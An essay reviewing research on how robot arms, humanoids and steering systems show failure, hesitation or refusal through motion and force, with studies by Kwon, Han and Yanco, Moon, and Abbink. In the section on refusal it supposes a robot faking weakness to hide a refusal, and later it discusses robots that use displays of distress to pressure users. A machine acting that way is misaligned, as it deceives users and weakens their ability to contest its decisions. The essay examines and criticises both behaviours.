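A person who has just told the robot to lift the cup already knows the goal, so the mime mainly confirms that the arm understood the command. They still need to know why the arm can't lift it. The average rank of the true cause improved from 3.02 to 1.98, a less complete improvement than for the goal.

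Participants rated five causes. If they also ranked all five, a random order would put the true cause at 3 on average, so people learned almost nothing about why the robot failed from watching it fail repeatedly. The new motions could hardly have brought the average to 1, because participants could reasonably choose either the true cause, such as the cup being too heavy, or the robot not being strong enough. Kwon and colleagues did not intend the motion to distinguish these, and it could not, since a strong arm with a heavy cup would move in the same way as a weak arm with a light one. Either way, the user should stop insisting and lighten the cup or lift it themselves.

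The three wrong answers, which call for other responses, were that the robot had broken down or its software had crashed, that it did not know how to do the task, and that it was waiting for permission. None of the answers was that the robot had decided not to lift the cup. The closest was that it was waiting for permission, since a robot doing so may be able to lift the cup and is holding back on purpose. The new motions lowered the average rating of the wrong causes, but the researchers report the three together, so we don't know how many viewers still thought the robot was waiting for permission.

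### People still wanted an explanation

Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, report less encouraging results for wordless explanation. In their experiment, 372 people watched a video of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions, it also shook its head.

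People wanted an explanation in all six cases. They saw the headshake as disobedience and could not tell what the arm movement was meant to achieve. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (Han, Phillips and Yanco, 2021) reports the experiment in full, along with a repeat 15 months later that led to the same main conclusions.

Han and Yanco asked people why they wanted an explanation. The most common reason, given by 26%, was that the robot had not done what they expected. Another 22% wanted the robot to confirm that it would do the task, would do it correctly, or was capable of it. About 12% wanted to repair or help the robot, and about 6% wanted to correct their own actions. Han and Yanco conclude that people take unclear behaviour as a sign that the robot needs fixing, though in this case people only had to move the cup a little closer.

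This result is more compatible with Kwon's than it seems. Baxter's repeated reaching resembles the repeated failures that Kwon and colleagues used for comparison, from which viewers also learned little about the cause. Han and Yanco's participants never saw a robot lean its whole body towards the cup. Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Kwon's chose the cause from a list, which is easier than thinking of one, although they also described it correctly in their own words more often after seeing the new motions. Han and Yanco's said whether the robot ought to explain itself, and someone who has guessed the cause correctly may still want to hear it confirmed.

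A smaller in-person study also found that people like to be told what went wrong. Ngo (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, had 24 people stand across a table from Fetch, a one-armed robot, while it failed to pick up a block. The block was too far away, too wide for the gripper, badly gripped or missing. Fetch looked at the place where it had failed and then, depending on the trial, did nothing more, moved its arm, spoke a sentence or used a projector to draw the problem on the table. When the block was too far away, for instance, the projector drew a red arc to mark the arm's reach.

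Participants valued movement as a signal of failure, but they also wanted the robot to announce the failure aloud. When the robot spoke, they agreed more strongly that a person should explain the failure in the same way, by 2 to 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. The projected pictures were rated about the same as the gestures, even though the pictures showed the reason for the failure without words. But Ngo asked how people felt about the explanations, not whether they could name the cause, so the pictures may have been more informative than the ratings suggest.

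A robot that can speak in time can say "the cup is too heavy", so acting out the failure is mainly useful where speech won't work. Even there, it can show only failures in which something stops the hand from moving to where it should go. It cannot show that the gripper is too small or that the camera has failed, and two of Ngo's four failures were of these kinds.

### From "cannot" to "will not"

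Suppose the arm can lift the cracked glass from the kitchen table but its software decides that it should not. Designers could still use Kwon's method by programming the software to treat the hand as stuck. The arm would grip the glass, raise its elbow three times and convincingly act as if it were too weak for the job.

The person would notice that the task had stopped, but would think the robot was unable to continue when it had in fact refused. They would also see no point in insisting, because the robot would seem to be doing its best. Kwon's participants wanted to help the robot more when it acted out its failure. If the robot pretends that a cracked glass is too heavy, the person will probably pick it up, which is what the robot was trying to prevent.

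The deception may also lead the person to stop asking the arm to lift things it can lift, or to buy a stronger arm, which would refuse to lift the same glass. If they find out that the first arm could have lifted the glass, they have reason to doubt the mime the next time the arm really can't lift something.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied the same problem in spoken refusals. In their videos, one person tells a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. The robot has reason to refuse both because the act is wrong and because it might fail. The stated risk of failure is 10% for pushing, 50% for dropping and 100% for throwing. The researchers warn that a robot that mentions only its limited ability may give the impression that it sees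 nothing wrong with the request and would carry it out if it could.

The 97 participants each chose their preferred reply in three such situations, for a total of 291 choices. They chose the moral reason alone 132 times, both reasons together 126 times, a bare "I cannot do that" 20 times, and the robot's limited ability alone 13 times. An arm that mimes strain over a glass it could easily lift also gives limited ability as its only reason, and does so falsely, whereas the robot in those videos really was clumsy.

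Kwon's mime does not carry over to refusals, and a distinction made by Slavkovik and colleagues helps to explain why. They ask a machine that cannot carry out a request for an account, a record of what it tried and what happened. If the machine refuses, they ask for a justification, which has to show why it could not have decided differently. The mime works as an account because it replays an attempt and shows where the robot got stuck, but a robot that refuses may have no attempt to replay.

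The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. The mime is informative because the hand has to stay at x_f while the rest of the robot moves towards x_d. An arm that declines doesn't have to keep its hand at x_f. If designers remove that constraint and change nothing else in the formula, the best way to imitate a successful lift is to complete the lift.

### Whether movement can show the difference

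People can show without words whether they are unwilling or unable to do something, and even infants can tell the difference. In Behne, Carpenter and colleagues' *Unwilling versus unable*, a woman handed toys to infants but sometimes failed to give them one. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the child with the toy or played with it herself. At other times she was unable, for example because she dropped it by accident. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, while six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart. *Unwilling or unable?* found that 96 pet dogs also reacted differently depending on whether a person was unwilling or unable to give them food, even though the person's actions were similar and the dogs got nothing either way.

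These results show that behaviour can distinguish unwillingness from inability, but they are a poor model for a robot's refusal because the unwilling people were teasing or keeping the toy for themselves. A robot that holds back a cracked glass does so for the person's benefit, and making it look like it is teasing would be a mistake.

Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, came closer to testing the difference in a robot. They showed 63 people videos of the humanoid robot NAO failing at seven tasks. In one, it was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the viewers saw it drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability, and the other half saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it were unwilling to make the effort. Viewers rated how much control the robot had over its actions on a five-point scale, giving the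 clumsy robot an average of 2.12 and the careless one 2.80. They also blamed the careless robot a little more, with an average of 2.04 compared with 1.55 for the clumsy one.

Viewers therefore saw somewhat more intention when the robot visibly had the ability but used it for something else. But both average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, and the researchers did not separately check whether viewers saw the throwing as a lack of effort. They point out that the throwing was also more surprising, which by itself may make a robot seem to have a mind of its own. Viewers were about equally willing to help the robot in both cases. If the same holds for a real refusal, people may recognise some intention in it and still offer help the robot does not need.

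In Han and Yanco's headshake experiment, people made the opposite mistake. Baxter could not reach the cup, but they thought it was disobeying. They especially wanted it to explain its disobedience when it shook its head without moving its arm. This suggests that people are less likely to see a refusal when the robot visibly tries. If so, an arm meant to show refusal should avoid any sign of effort towards the goal, such as the movements Kwon's method produces.

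### What a declining motion would need

A truthful motion would first have to show that the arm still works. The robot could let go of the glass and move its hand freely, or lift an undamaged cup a little way and put it down. Lifting the glass itself and setting it back would be the clearest proof, but it would be reckless if the glass might break. If the robot lifts another object instead, the person may think it has confused the two.

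The motion should also depend on the command. If the arm makes the same small withdrawal each time the person repeats the order, then returns to rest when they cancel it, the person has some evidence that the robot is responding to the order. A jammed arm would not react this way. In Kwon's studies, the repetitions followed a fixed script of three attempts, so they could not provide this evidence.

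The arm then has to show its reason, which is the hardest part to convey through motion. It could point to the crack, but it would have nothing to point to if it refused because the drink was for someone else or because the person had already taken their medicine.

Mayol-Cuevas (2022), in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a robot that does some of this. It is a handheld tool that picks up and places coloured tiles while the user carries it between the stacks and the board. If the user tries to pick up a black tile when the pattern needs no more of them, the robot does not take it and points to the red stack instead. The robot has just been picking up tiles, so the user knows it can, and the pointing shows them what to do next. They still have to work out that the pattern needs no more black tiles. Mayol-Cuevas does not report whether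 people understood this or whether some of them thought the gripper had failed.

No study seems to have tested whether viewers can tell an arm that is refusing a task from one that cannot do it. It would not be hard to show viewers the same arm leaving the same glass on the table because it was refusing to lift it, because the glass was too heavy, or because a motor had failed. Viewers would then say which reason applied and what they would do next. Unlike Kwon's participants, they would need "it decided not to" as a possible answer.

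Recent work on expressive arms also leaves out refusal. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed arm motions to express confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear and inactivity, and for every motion, viewers picked the intended state more often than chance. They point out that a robot may be physically able to act and still be unsure whether it should, a case Kwon's method does not cover. But a robot that declines may be sure that it should not act. Their model associates watchful retreat with fear, so an arm that backs away from the cracked glass to show it has decided may look frightened of the glass.

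## Hesitating, shrugging and backing away

When two people reach for the same object at the same moment, they often stop short, pull back a little and start again until one of them takes it. AJung Moon, a roboticist at McGill University, and several colleagues have worked to make robot arms hesitate in the same way. They call the situation a resource conflict. Although the robot has been given no order to refuse, it has to show through movement alone that it is holding back, and leave the person time to respond.

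### Copying a human hesitation

*Did you see it hesitate?* (Moon, Parker and colleagues, 2011) compared human arm motions with and without a hesitation. Moon's thesis, *What should a robot do?* (2012), then found in a pilot experiment and six online surveys that people saw hesitation in a robot that copied hesitant human motions.

Replaying a recording would work only if every reach covered the same distance. Moon therefore looked for a pattern of speeding up and slowing down characteristic of the recorded hesitations, and called it the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile. Software can apply this pattern to a reach of any length.

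In one run of robot software based on the profile, the hand sets out towards an object about 40 centimetres away. The software detects a conflict when the hand has covered about 3 centimetres and is moving at 11 centimetres per second, with an acceleration of 0.26 metres per second squared. Over the next 0.56 seconds, the hand goes from accelerating to braking at 0.32 metres per second squared. The braking then fades, and after another 0.61 seconds the hand has almost stopped, 12 centimetres from where it began. From there it can return at once, or hover with small, jerky movements and reach for the object again if the person leaves it free.

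In this run, the hand travels about 9 centimetres after the software detects the conflict, whereas an industrial robot would normally halt abruptly. A robot can hesitate this way only if it detects the other hand early enough.

Moon also compared the gesture with an abrupt stop in a task that people shared with the robot. Participants recognised the hesitation, as online viewers had, but it did not significantly change their opinion of the robot or the team's performance.

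### A robot that may try again

The 2012 gesture replaced a safety stop. Moon's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Negotiating with robots*, also gave the robot a way to press its claim to an object. Its software, the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, plans the arm's motion in real time in response to what the person does. The arm can pause short of the object, draw back if the person keeps coming, or try again if the person holds back. In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) explain that they based the features of these movements on hesitations that people use to negotiate with each other.

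In the thesis's experiments, the person and the robot often needed the same thing at the same time. When the robot negotiated, pairs resolved these conflicts faster and task outcomes were significantly better, with no loss of safety. Moon and colleagues also report positive results compared with a robot that simply stopped.

In an interview for *The Cobot Experience* (2020), a series about robots that work alongside people, Moon says the hesitating robot was compared with one that always gave way. That makes the result harder to interpret, because a robot that always gives way loses time at every conflict, so a more persistent robot might finish sooner even if its movements expressed nothing. To separate the effect of persistence from that of expressive movement, researchers would need to test a third robot that is just as persistent but doesn't hesitate. That test seems worth running, because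 expressive movement made no significant difference to performance in the 2012 study.

Moon also says in *The Cobot Experience* that people tend to yield to a very persistent robot. Designers can tune how readily the robot gives way, but at the time of the interview Moon had not yet studied the effects. If the robot were set to be very stubborn, the person would still be free to take the object but might rarely do so.

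### Why hesitation leaves room to object

Suppose the arm in the kitchen starts towards the cracked glass, stops short, draws back a few centimetres and waits. If the person repeats the command, the arm goes ahead, and if they cancel it, the arm returns to rest. The person can see that the arm works and is responding to them, and they can contest the pause without finding a button. They could do neither if the arm froze, and if it fetched the cup instead, it would already have made the choice for them.

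However, hesitating would mislead the person if the software had already ruled out lifting the glass, because a hesitating arm looks undecided and people will expect their reply to affect what it does. Hesitation therefore suits commands that the user is entitled to insist on, such as an emergency command that risks damage only to the robot. A firm withdrawal would be more accurate if the robot is protecting someone else and will not give way.

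Hesitation also doesn't show why the robot has stopped. People who reach for the same object as a robot can work out the reason, since their own hand is in the way. In the kitchen there is no other hand, so the pause might mean that the glass is cracked, that the arm can't identify which glass the person wants, or that its software is slow.

Knight (2017) found a similar weakness in a robotic chair that had to ask people to let it past by movement alone. Each of 28 people saw it pause, move from side to side, and move forwards and back. The pause was the least clear signal that the chair needed to get past. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Journal Paper Published*, 63 people who watched a humanoid robot give spoken answers to requests were more likely to remember its hesitant answers as rejections than its fluent ones. But those answers contained words, and the hesitation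 only changed how people interpreted them.

### What viewers see in a hesitant arm

The clearest evidence on how people interpret a hesitant robot arm comes from Bector and colleagues, who designed arm motions to express confidence, curiosity, hesitance and fear. They describe each state by its commitment, meaning how far the robot moves towards or away from its goal, and its vigilance, meaning how much of its movement it spends looking around. Hesitance lies near the middle of both scales, and fear combines strong withdrawal with high vigilance.

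To turn these scales into motion, they split the velocity of the robot's hand into a part that points straight at the object and a part at right angles to it. If v is the hand's velocity and ĝ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the hand to the object, the rate of progress is:

ρ = v · ĝ

The hand approaches the object when ρ is positive and retreats when ρ is negative. Movement at right angles to ĝ takes the hand around the object, so a wrist camera sees it from another side. A hesitant arm alternates between approaching and retreating, with pauses in between, while a curious arm moves around the object as it approaches.

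Fifty-five people watched animations of the four motions. The hesitant arm moved forward slowly, paused five times for 1.67 seconds and backed off three times by 5 centimetres. The fearful arm paused four times, jerked back once by 6 centimetres and shivered. For the hesitant arm, 34 people chose "hesitant" from a list and 14 chose "fearful". Before seeing the list, they had described the motion in their own words, most often using the word "confused".

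Someone who thinks the arm is confused will probably repeat the command or point to the right glass, trying to help with a problem the robot doesn't have. Viewers in earlier studies similarly mistook a refusal or a failure for something else. The study can't show how many people would have seen reluctance to obey, because its list included "none" and "other" but not refusal, and no one had told any of the arms to approach the object.

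Exaggerating a robot arm's hesitation can make it look more hesitant, but may also make it look more frightened. Bector and colleagues changed one feature of the motion at a time and asked people which of two versions expressed the intended state more strongly. Of those who preferred one version, 54 thought five retreats looked more hesitant than a single retreat, and one person thought the opposite. Longer pauses and a slower approach also made the arm look more hesitant, but all three changes made the fearful arm look more fearful too. Larger retreats also looked more hesitant, by 42 votes to 8, but the researchers did not test that change on the fearful arm.

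Viewers saw all four animations together, so they could have matched some of them to labels by elimination. The pace would also be a problem in practice. The hesitant arm's pauses alone total more than eight seconds, which is acceptable at a kitchen table but far too long for a wheelchair approaching a stair.

### Hands on hips or a shrug

A robot with arms and shoulders can use the gestures people make when they object. Naughton and Williams (2021), in *How to Tune your Draggin'*, tested two of them on the small humanoid NAO. They filmed the robot during a game of Battleship, from one player's viewpoint. When the opponent leaves the room, that player asks the robot either to cheat by adding pegs to the opponent's ships or to look inside the opponent's wallet for money.

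The robot always objects, either by asking "Are you sure you should be asking me to do that?" or by saying "You shouldn't ask me to do that, it's wrong!" As it speaks, it puts its hands on its hips or shrugs, and looks at the camera or away. Each participant heard one request and one reply, and saw all four combinations of gesture and gaze. Naughton and Williams recruited 200 people online and kept 108, excluding the rest mostly because their written answers suggested they were bots or had not paid attention.

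The researchers converted all ratings to a scale of about 100 points. Compared with its rating after an introductory video, the robot's likeability hardly changed when it shrugged (up 0.2 points) and fell by 8.3 points when it put its hands on its hips. Viewers also rated the shrugging robot slightly more appropriate than the one with its hands on its hips (88 versus 83). Gaze had no effect on either rating.

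Strangely, the shrug made viewers think the robot considered the request both more permissible (24.7 against 21.8) and more wrong (24.7 against 22.3). Both differences were small compared with the standard deviation of about 25 points, and the statistical evidence for them was moderate.

The contradiction may come from the wrongness scale, and would disappear if a low score meant "very wrong". Viewers gave the robot an average of only about 23 for how wrong it thought the request was, although it had just objected to it. Their own ratings of the requests' wrongness were even lower, at about 12 to 18, yet they also thought the requests hardly permissible. If low scores did mean "very wrong", the shrug would have made the robot's objection look a little weaker. Naughton and Williams do not suggest this, although it would fit their remark that the gestures affected both judgements as intended.

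If that reading is right, designers must choose between a gesture that people like better and one that objects more strongly. The wording also affected the robot's likeability, which fell by about 8 points when the robot asked the question but by less than 1 when it rebuked the player. Many viewers found the question condescending or "sassy".

None of this shows that people would recognise either gesture as a refusal. The robot spoke in every video, and captions repeated its words, so the gestures only had to add to an objection that viewers had already heard or read. A silent shrug might just as well mean that the robot doesn't know where the wallet is. To test the gestures alone, the researchers would have needed to show videos without speech and ask viewers whether the robot was going to obey. Even if viewers had recognised the refusal, the finding would apply only to robots with hips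 and shoulders.

### An arm that draws back from people

A robot doesn't need a humanlike body to back away. Engineers have applied the idea of a hesitating arm to wheeled robots that meet people at narrow passages. In one version, the robot reverses 19 centimetres in a second and then stops, to show that the person can go first.

Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, use withdrawal to express rejection. Their robot is a small six-jointed arm covered in stretch fabric, with a sensor that measures how close a person is. The software calculates a momentary "dislike" n, which grows as the person comes closer, and adds it up ten times a second:

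s_t = n_t + c × s_{t−1}

Here s is the accumulated dislike, and c, which is 0.7 in the paper's example, sets how much of it remains from one step to the next. While s is below a threshold, the arm acts as if it were putting up with the person. It slumps, breathes deeply or jitters, depending on how dominant its designers made its personality, and the movement grows with s. When s passes the threshold, the arm escapes, pushes the person away or makes a movement like a strike.

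If the person's hand stays where it is, n stays the same and s rises towards n / (1 − c). In the researchers' example, a hand 30 centimetres away gives n a value of 0.25 if the software counts the person as a friend. The value of s then rises towards 0.83, passing the threshold for friends, 0.75, after seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. For an acquaintance at the same distance, n is 0.56 and the threshold is 2.0, so s levels off at about 1.87 and the arm never pulls away. The researchers reason that people show dislike more freely to their friends.

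The build-up could give people a chance to notice the arm's reaction and move back before it acts, but 0.7 seconds is too short to recognise deep breathing. People also can't tell why the arm reacts as it does, because that depends on a label the researchers choose before the interaction starts. Two people could hold a hand at the same distance and get opposite responses. If someone insists by staying close, the dislike keeps growing and the arm reacts more strongly, whereas Moon's hesitating arm can give way.

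Yonezawa and colleagues have shown that the software can produce these movements but have not yet tested them on users, so nobody knows whether people would take them for rejection, fear or a fault. The researchers warn that rejection may distress people, especially from a robot they know well, and recommend telling users about the robot's behaviour in advance.

### Informing people or pressing them

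A person may give way to a reluctant robot because they have learned something useful from its display, or because the display has made them uncomfortable. In 2014, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz published an experiment, *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, in which people told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. When the robot protested aloud and acted distressed, people were significantly less likely to make it finish the job. They also felt less comfortable giving the order.

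The experiment shows that a protest can stop people from insisting. It doesn't show how much a silent display would achieve, because the robot also pleaded in words. People learned that the robot had built the tower and appeared to mind losing it, but they didn't learn of any danger. A robot could put on the same display in response to any order. Briggs and Scheutz hoped that robots could talk operators out of unethical commands, but they also discuss the ethical risks of using displays of emotion to influence people.

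Guilt may be part of the explanation. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, a researcher named Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can pretend to be distressed. The article also mentions a study in which people were less willing to hit a robot with a hammer after hearing a story about its personality and experiences. Neither pretended distress nor a personal story has any bearing on whether a command is sensible.

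Movements that show no distress may also influence people more than they inform them. In Knight's study of the robotic chair, a gesture's clarity was not the best predictor of whether people made way. A designer who counted only how often people moved aside could therefore choose a gesture that people did not understand.

Counting how often people give way to a robot can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot refuses 100 commands, 50 rightly and 50 by mistake. When it gestures plainly towards the hazard, people accept 45 of the justified refusals and overrule 40 of the mistaken ones, so they give way 55 times and decide correctly 85 times. When it slumps sadly, they accept 48 of the justified refusals but overrule only 5 of the mistaken ones. They then give way 93 times but decide correctly only 53 times, little better than chance.

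Researchers could measure this by having the robot refuse some commands for good reasons and others by mistake. The experiments described here did not make that comparison. Both requests in the Battleship videos were plainly wrong, so viewers never had a mistaken objection to overrule. The tower experiment measured whether the robot could dissuade people, whether or not its objection was justified.

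A robot may be justified in putting some pressure on its user when it is protecting another person and the user isn't paying attention. People accept an unpleasantly loud alarm because it signals an emergency. The case is weaker for a machine that someone depends on all day. If a wheelchair slumped or shivered whenever its user steered close to a door frame, she might feel sorry for it and become reluctant to overrule it. She might then start avoiding narrow doorways, even though the joystick still let her through.

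A robot can influence people without appearing emotional. In *The Cobot Experience*, Moon points out that people tend to match the pace of a robot they work with, so a factory could speed up its workers by making the robot slightly faster. Moon asks when this influence becomes harmful. The same question applies to a robot that slows people down by hesitating, particularly if they adapt without noticing that they have given way.

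## Steering wheels that push back

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel. The driver can feel when the automation is steering a different way and respond immediately through the wheel, whereas someone watching a robot arm hesitate has to judge its intentions by eye.

### A spring around the preferred angle

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe the usual design. The automation works out from its sensors which steering angle it prefers, and a motor pulls the wheel towards that angle as a spring would. Software calculates the pull:

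torque = K × (preferred angle − actual angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (Nm). K, the stiffness of this virtual spring, sets how forcefully the machine holds the wheel at its target angle. Abbink and colleagues call this the level of haptic authority.

Suppose the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the preferred angle. If K is 0.1 Nm per degree, the wheel pulls back with a torque of 1 Nm; if K is 0.5, the torque is 5 Nm. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, the driver's hands must resist a force of about 5 newtons in the first case and 26 in the second, roughly the weight of 0.5 and 2.7 kilograms.

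When K is zero, the driver steers alone. If K is so high that the driver can't turn the wheel, the car in effect steers itself. Designers can set K anywhere in between, and the software can change it during the drive. In one of their systems, Abbink and colleagues made the wheel stiffer as the car drifted towards the edge of its lane.

A stiffer spring helps more when the automation is right but is harder to overpower when the automation is wrong. Abbink and colleagues report an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie that shows both effects. With the guidance, drivers followed their lane at least 30% more accurately and needed to look at the road about 29% less. But when objects were placed in the middle of the guided path, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more of them than drivers without it, even though Griffiths and Gillespie had made the spring weak so that drivers could leave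 the path. Evidently, a driver can be strong enough to overpower the spring and still lose too much time doing so.

### What the driver can tell from the force

The direction of the pull shows which way the automation is steering. Its strength is harder to interpret because it depends on both the stiffness and the size of the disagreement. A pull of 5 Nm could come from a disagreement of 10 degrees at a stiffness of 0.5 Nm per degree, or from one of 50 degrees at 0.1 Nm per degree. If the stiffness never changes, drivers can learn what a given pull means. If it does change, they can tell the two cases apart by moving the wheel slightly. Turning it two degrees further against the pull adds 1 Nm at the higher stiffness but only 0.2 Nm at the lower.

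Drivers also have to distinguish the pull from everything else they feel in the wheel. The automation adds its torque to the wheel's ordinary friction and springiness, so drivers may mistake a gentle correction for the effect of a sloping road or a crosswind and not realize it is deliberate.

A driver cannot tell from the force alone why the wheel is pulling. A pull to the left feels the same whether the car has detected a cyclist on the right, is cutting the bend or has mistaken a line of tar for a lane marking. Drivers can work out the reason if they can see the cyclist, but not if the cyclist is in their blind spot, where the warning matters most.

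Some designs make it easier to guess why the automation is resisting. The automation can leave the control free and push back only near a boundary, more strongly as the boundary gets closer, instead of pulling the driver towards a preferred path. The driver at least knows that something lies in that direction. Abbink and colleagues built an accelerator pedal that stiffens as the car gets closer to the one in front, which the driver is usually already looking at. However, the pedal can only oppose acceleration, so if it became too stiff to press, neither the driver nor the automation could speed the car up.

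### Opposing one path without choosing another

A spring that pulls the steering wheel towards a single angle always pushes the driver towards one specific alternative, which can be a problem when something suddenly blocks the road. The car may detect the obstacle correctly but be bad at choosing which side to pass it on. Abbink and colleagues prefer to leave that choice to the driver. They add that manufacturers may not want responsibility for deciding between hitting a pedestrian and driving into a ditch.

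Della Penna and several colleagues, including Abbink, opposed only the dangerous course by reducing the wheel's stiffness around the angle that led into the obstacle. In very urgent situations they made the stiffness negative, so that the wheel pushed away from that angle instead of springing back to it. Suppose the obstacle is straight ahead and the stiffness there is −0.2 Nm per degree. If the driver turns 5 degrees to the left, the wheel pushes further left with a torque of 1 Nm, and it does the same to the right if the driver turns right. Holding the wheel straight therefore takes effort.

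The wheel resists the current course without imposing another, so the driver can still choose any course except straight on. In a driving simulator, this design led to fewer crashes than unassisted steering, and drivers used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. The driver can see the reason for the resistance through the windscreen, unless only the sensors have detected the obstacle.

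### Four guidelines

Abbink and colleagues drew four guidelines from earlier research on automation. The person should:

1. always remain in control, even though the level of automation may change gradually, at the person's request or the machine's;
2. get constant feedback on what the automation does and where its limits lie;
3. keep interacting with the automation throughout;
4. benefit from better performance, a lower workload or both.

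They argue that haptic shared control can meet all four. The driver remains in control as long as the machine's force never exceeds what a person can produce. For as long as the driver holds the wheel, they get feedback from the machine and interact with it. The driver can relax and ignore the force, tense the arms to resist it, or give way to it. Some of this happens by reflex.

Of the four guidelines, the first protects the driver's ability to contest the machine's steering. But drivers differ in strength, and a force that a healthy adult can overcome for two seconds may be too strong for someone with arthritis, or for anyone who has to resist it for a minute. The guidelines also don't require the machine to show its reason, so a wheel could meet all four without the driver knowing what it was reacting to.

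The evidence is strongest for the fourth guideline and mostly concerns short-term performance. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually compared haptic guidance with unassisted driving, not with other kinds of automation, and often assumed that the automation made no mistakes. They expect drivers to catch errors more easily when they can feel the automation's actions continuously, but say this is unproven. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018), Abbink, Carlson and colleagues more bluntly criticize their field for a "rather self-confirming approach" in which researchers, themselves included, test a system on the task they designed it for and so never expose its limits. Performance on an easy road with perfect sensors is almost irrelevant to judging a wheel that is meant to let people object.

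### Corrections outside the driver's hands

The automation can also add its own steering to the driver's between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Engineers call this mixed-input or input-mixing shared control, and the blending formula for the wheelchair describes one version of it.

Suppose the driver turns the steering wheel 10 degrees to the left and the software adds 6 degrees to the right. The car responds as if the driver had turned only 4 degrees to the left. (This ignores the gearing between the steering wheel and the road wheels.) To get 10 degrees, the driver would have to turn the wheel to 16. If the software then increased its correction to 12 degrees, the car would be back at 4. With haptic shared control, turning the wheel 10 degrees always steers the car by 10 degrees, however hard the driver had to push.

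Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe a "haptic flight director" that does let pilots feel what an aircraft's automation is doing. While the pilot keeps the stick centred, the automatic controller flies the aircraft. The pilot feels the controller's actions as forces on the stick and has to resist them to keep it centred. To add a command, the pilot moves the stick away from the centre. Resisting the force therefore means accepting what the automation is doing, whereas on a guided steering wheel it means objecting. Abbink, Mulder and Boer argue that pilots will find it hard to know when and how to disagree, because it is unclear what commands the automation is sending to the aircraft. They also expect pilots to lose their feel for how the aircraft handles, since its response to the stick keeps changing.

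*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* adds that mixing the inputs gives the machine the final say over steering and, unless designers provide separate feedback, hides its activity. The paper proposes that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, before the vehicle's movement shows the result. A driver might need a second to see that the car is not turning as expected, and at 100 kilometres per hour it travels 28 metres in that time.

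### The Delft simulator study

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested what drivers think of a steering wheel that opposes them. The team includes Abbink, and most of its members work at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 used a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car had no working accelerator or brake and travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour along a two-lane road, where drivers had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles.

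Each driver completed one drive without automation and eight with it. Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control, and the other four used traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers at any moment. During every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The researchers had told drivers that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

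The researchers measured conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's whenever the two were opposed and above 0.2 Nm. After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10. The more conflict there was, the less they felt that the car had understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The researchers also expected drivers to feel they understood the car less when there was more conflict, but found no reliable link (slope −0.13, p = 0.20).

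This suggests that drivers take an opposing force as a sign that the car has misread them, and that the amount of force has little to do with whether they can make sense of the car. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and it did not test whether the two slopes differed. It also asked drivers whether they felt they understood the car, but not what they thought it was doing. A driver who realized that the car had not detected the motorcyclist and one who thought it was cutting a corner could both have given a high rating.

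The car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the forces may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That is useful for comfort, but it also means a designer can improve drivers' ratings of feeling understood by making the wheel softer, even when the driver ought to feel opposition.

In contrast, with haptic shared control alone, more conflict went with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control (slope 0.39, p = 0.01). Perhaps drivers who pushed against the wheel and got their way felt their own authority. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers examined many combinations of measures and ratings without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some will have looked significant by chance. In their written answers, some drivers also said that forces against their intention made them feel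 that control was being taken away. Two said that subtle forces helped them understand what the car intended, while another found strong ones intrusive.

Drivers reacted to the failure sooner with haptic shared control than with traded control, and their peak force was lower. But the researchers detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in timing.

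George and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, not as general findings about drivers. Neither mode was state of the art, most participants were students or academics, and nobody risks injury in a simulator. They also note that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control. For refusal, the most important limitation is that the driver was always right about the motorcyclist. The researchers suggest studying the opposite case, in which the car has noticed a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. In that case, the best outcome would be for the driver to feel the opposition and give way.

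### How the machine can answer a push

When a driver pushes against the wheel, the machine's simplest response is to keep resisting. The spring in the 10-degree example pulls for as long as the driver holds the wheel away from the preferred angle. Holding it there is tiring, but the driver never loses track of the car's position, and the pull stops as soon as the wheel reaches the preferred angle.

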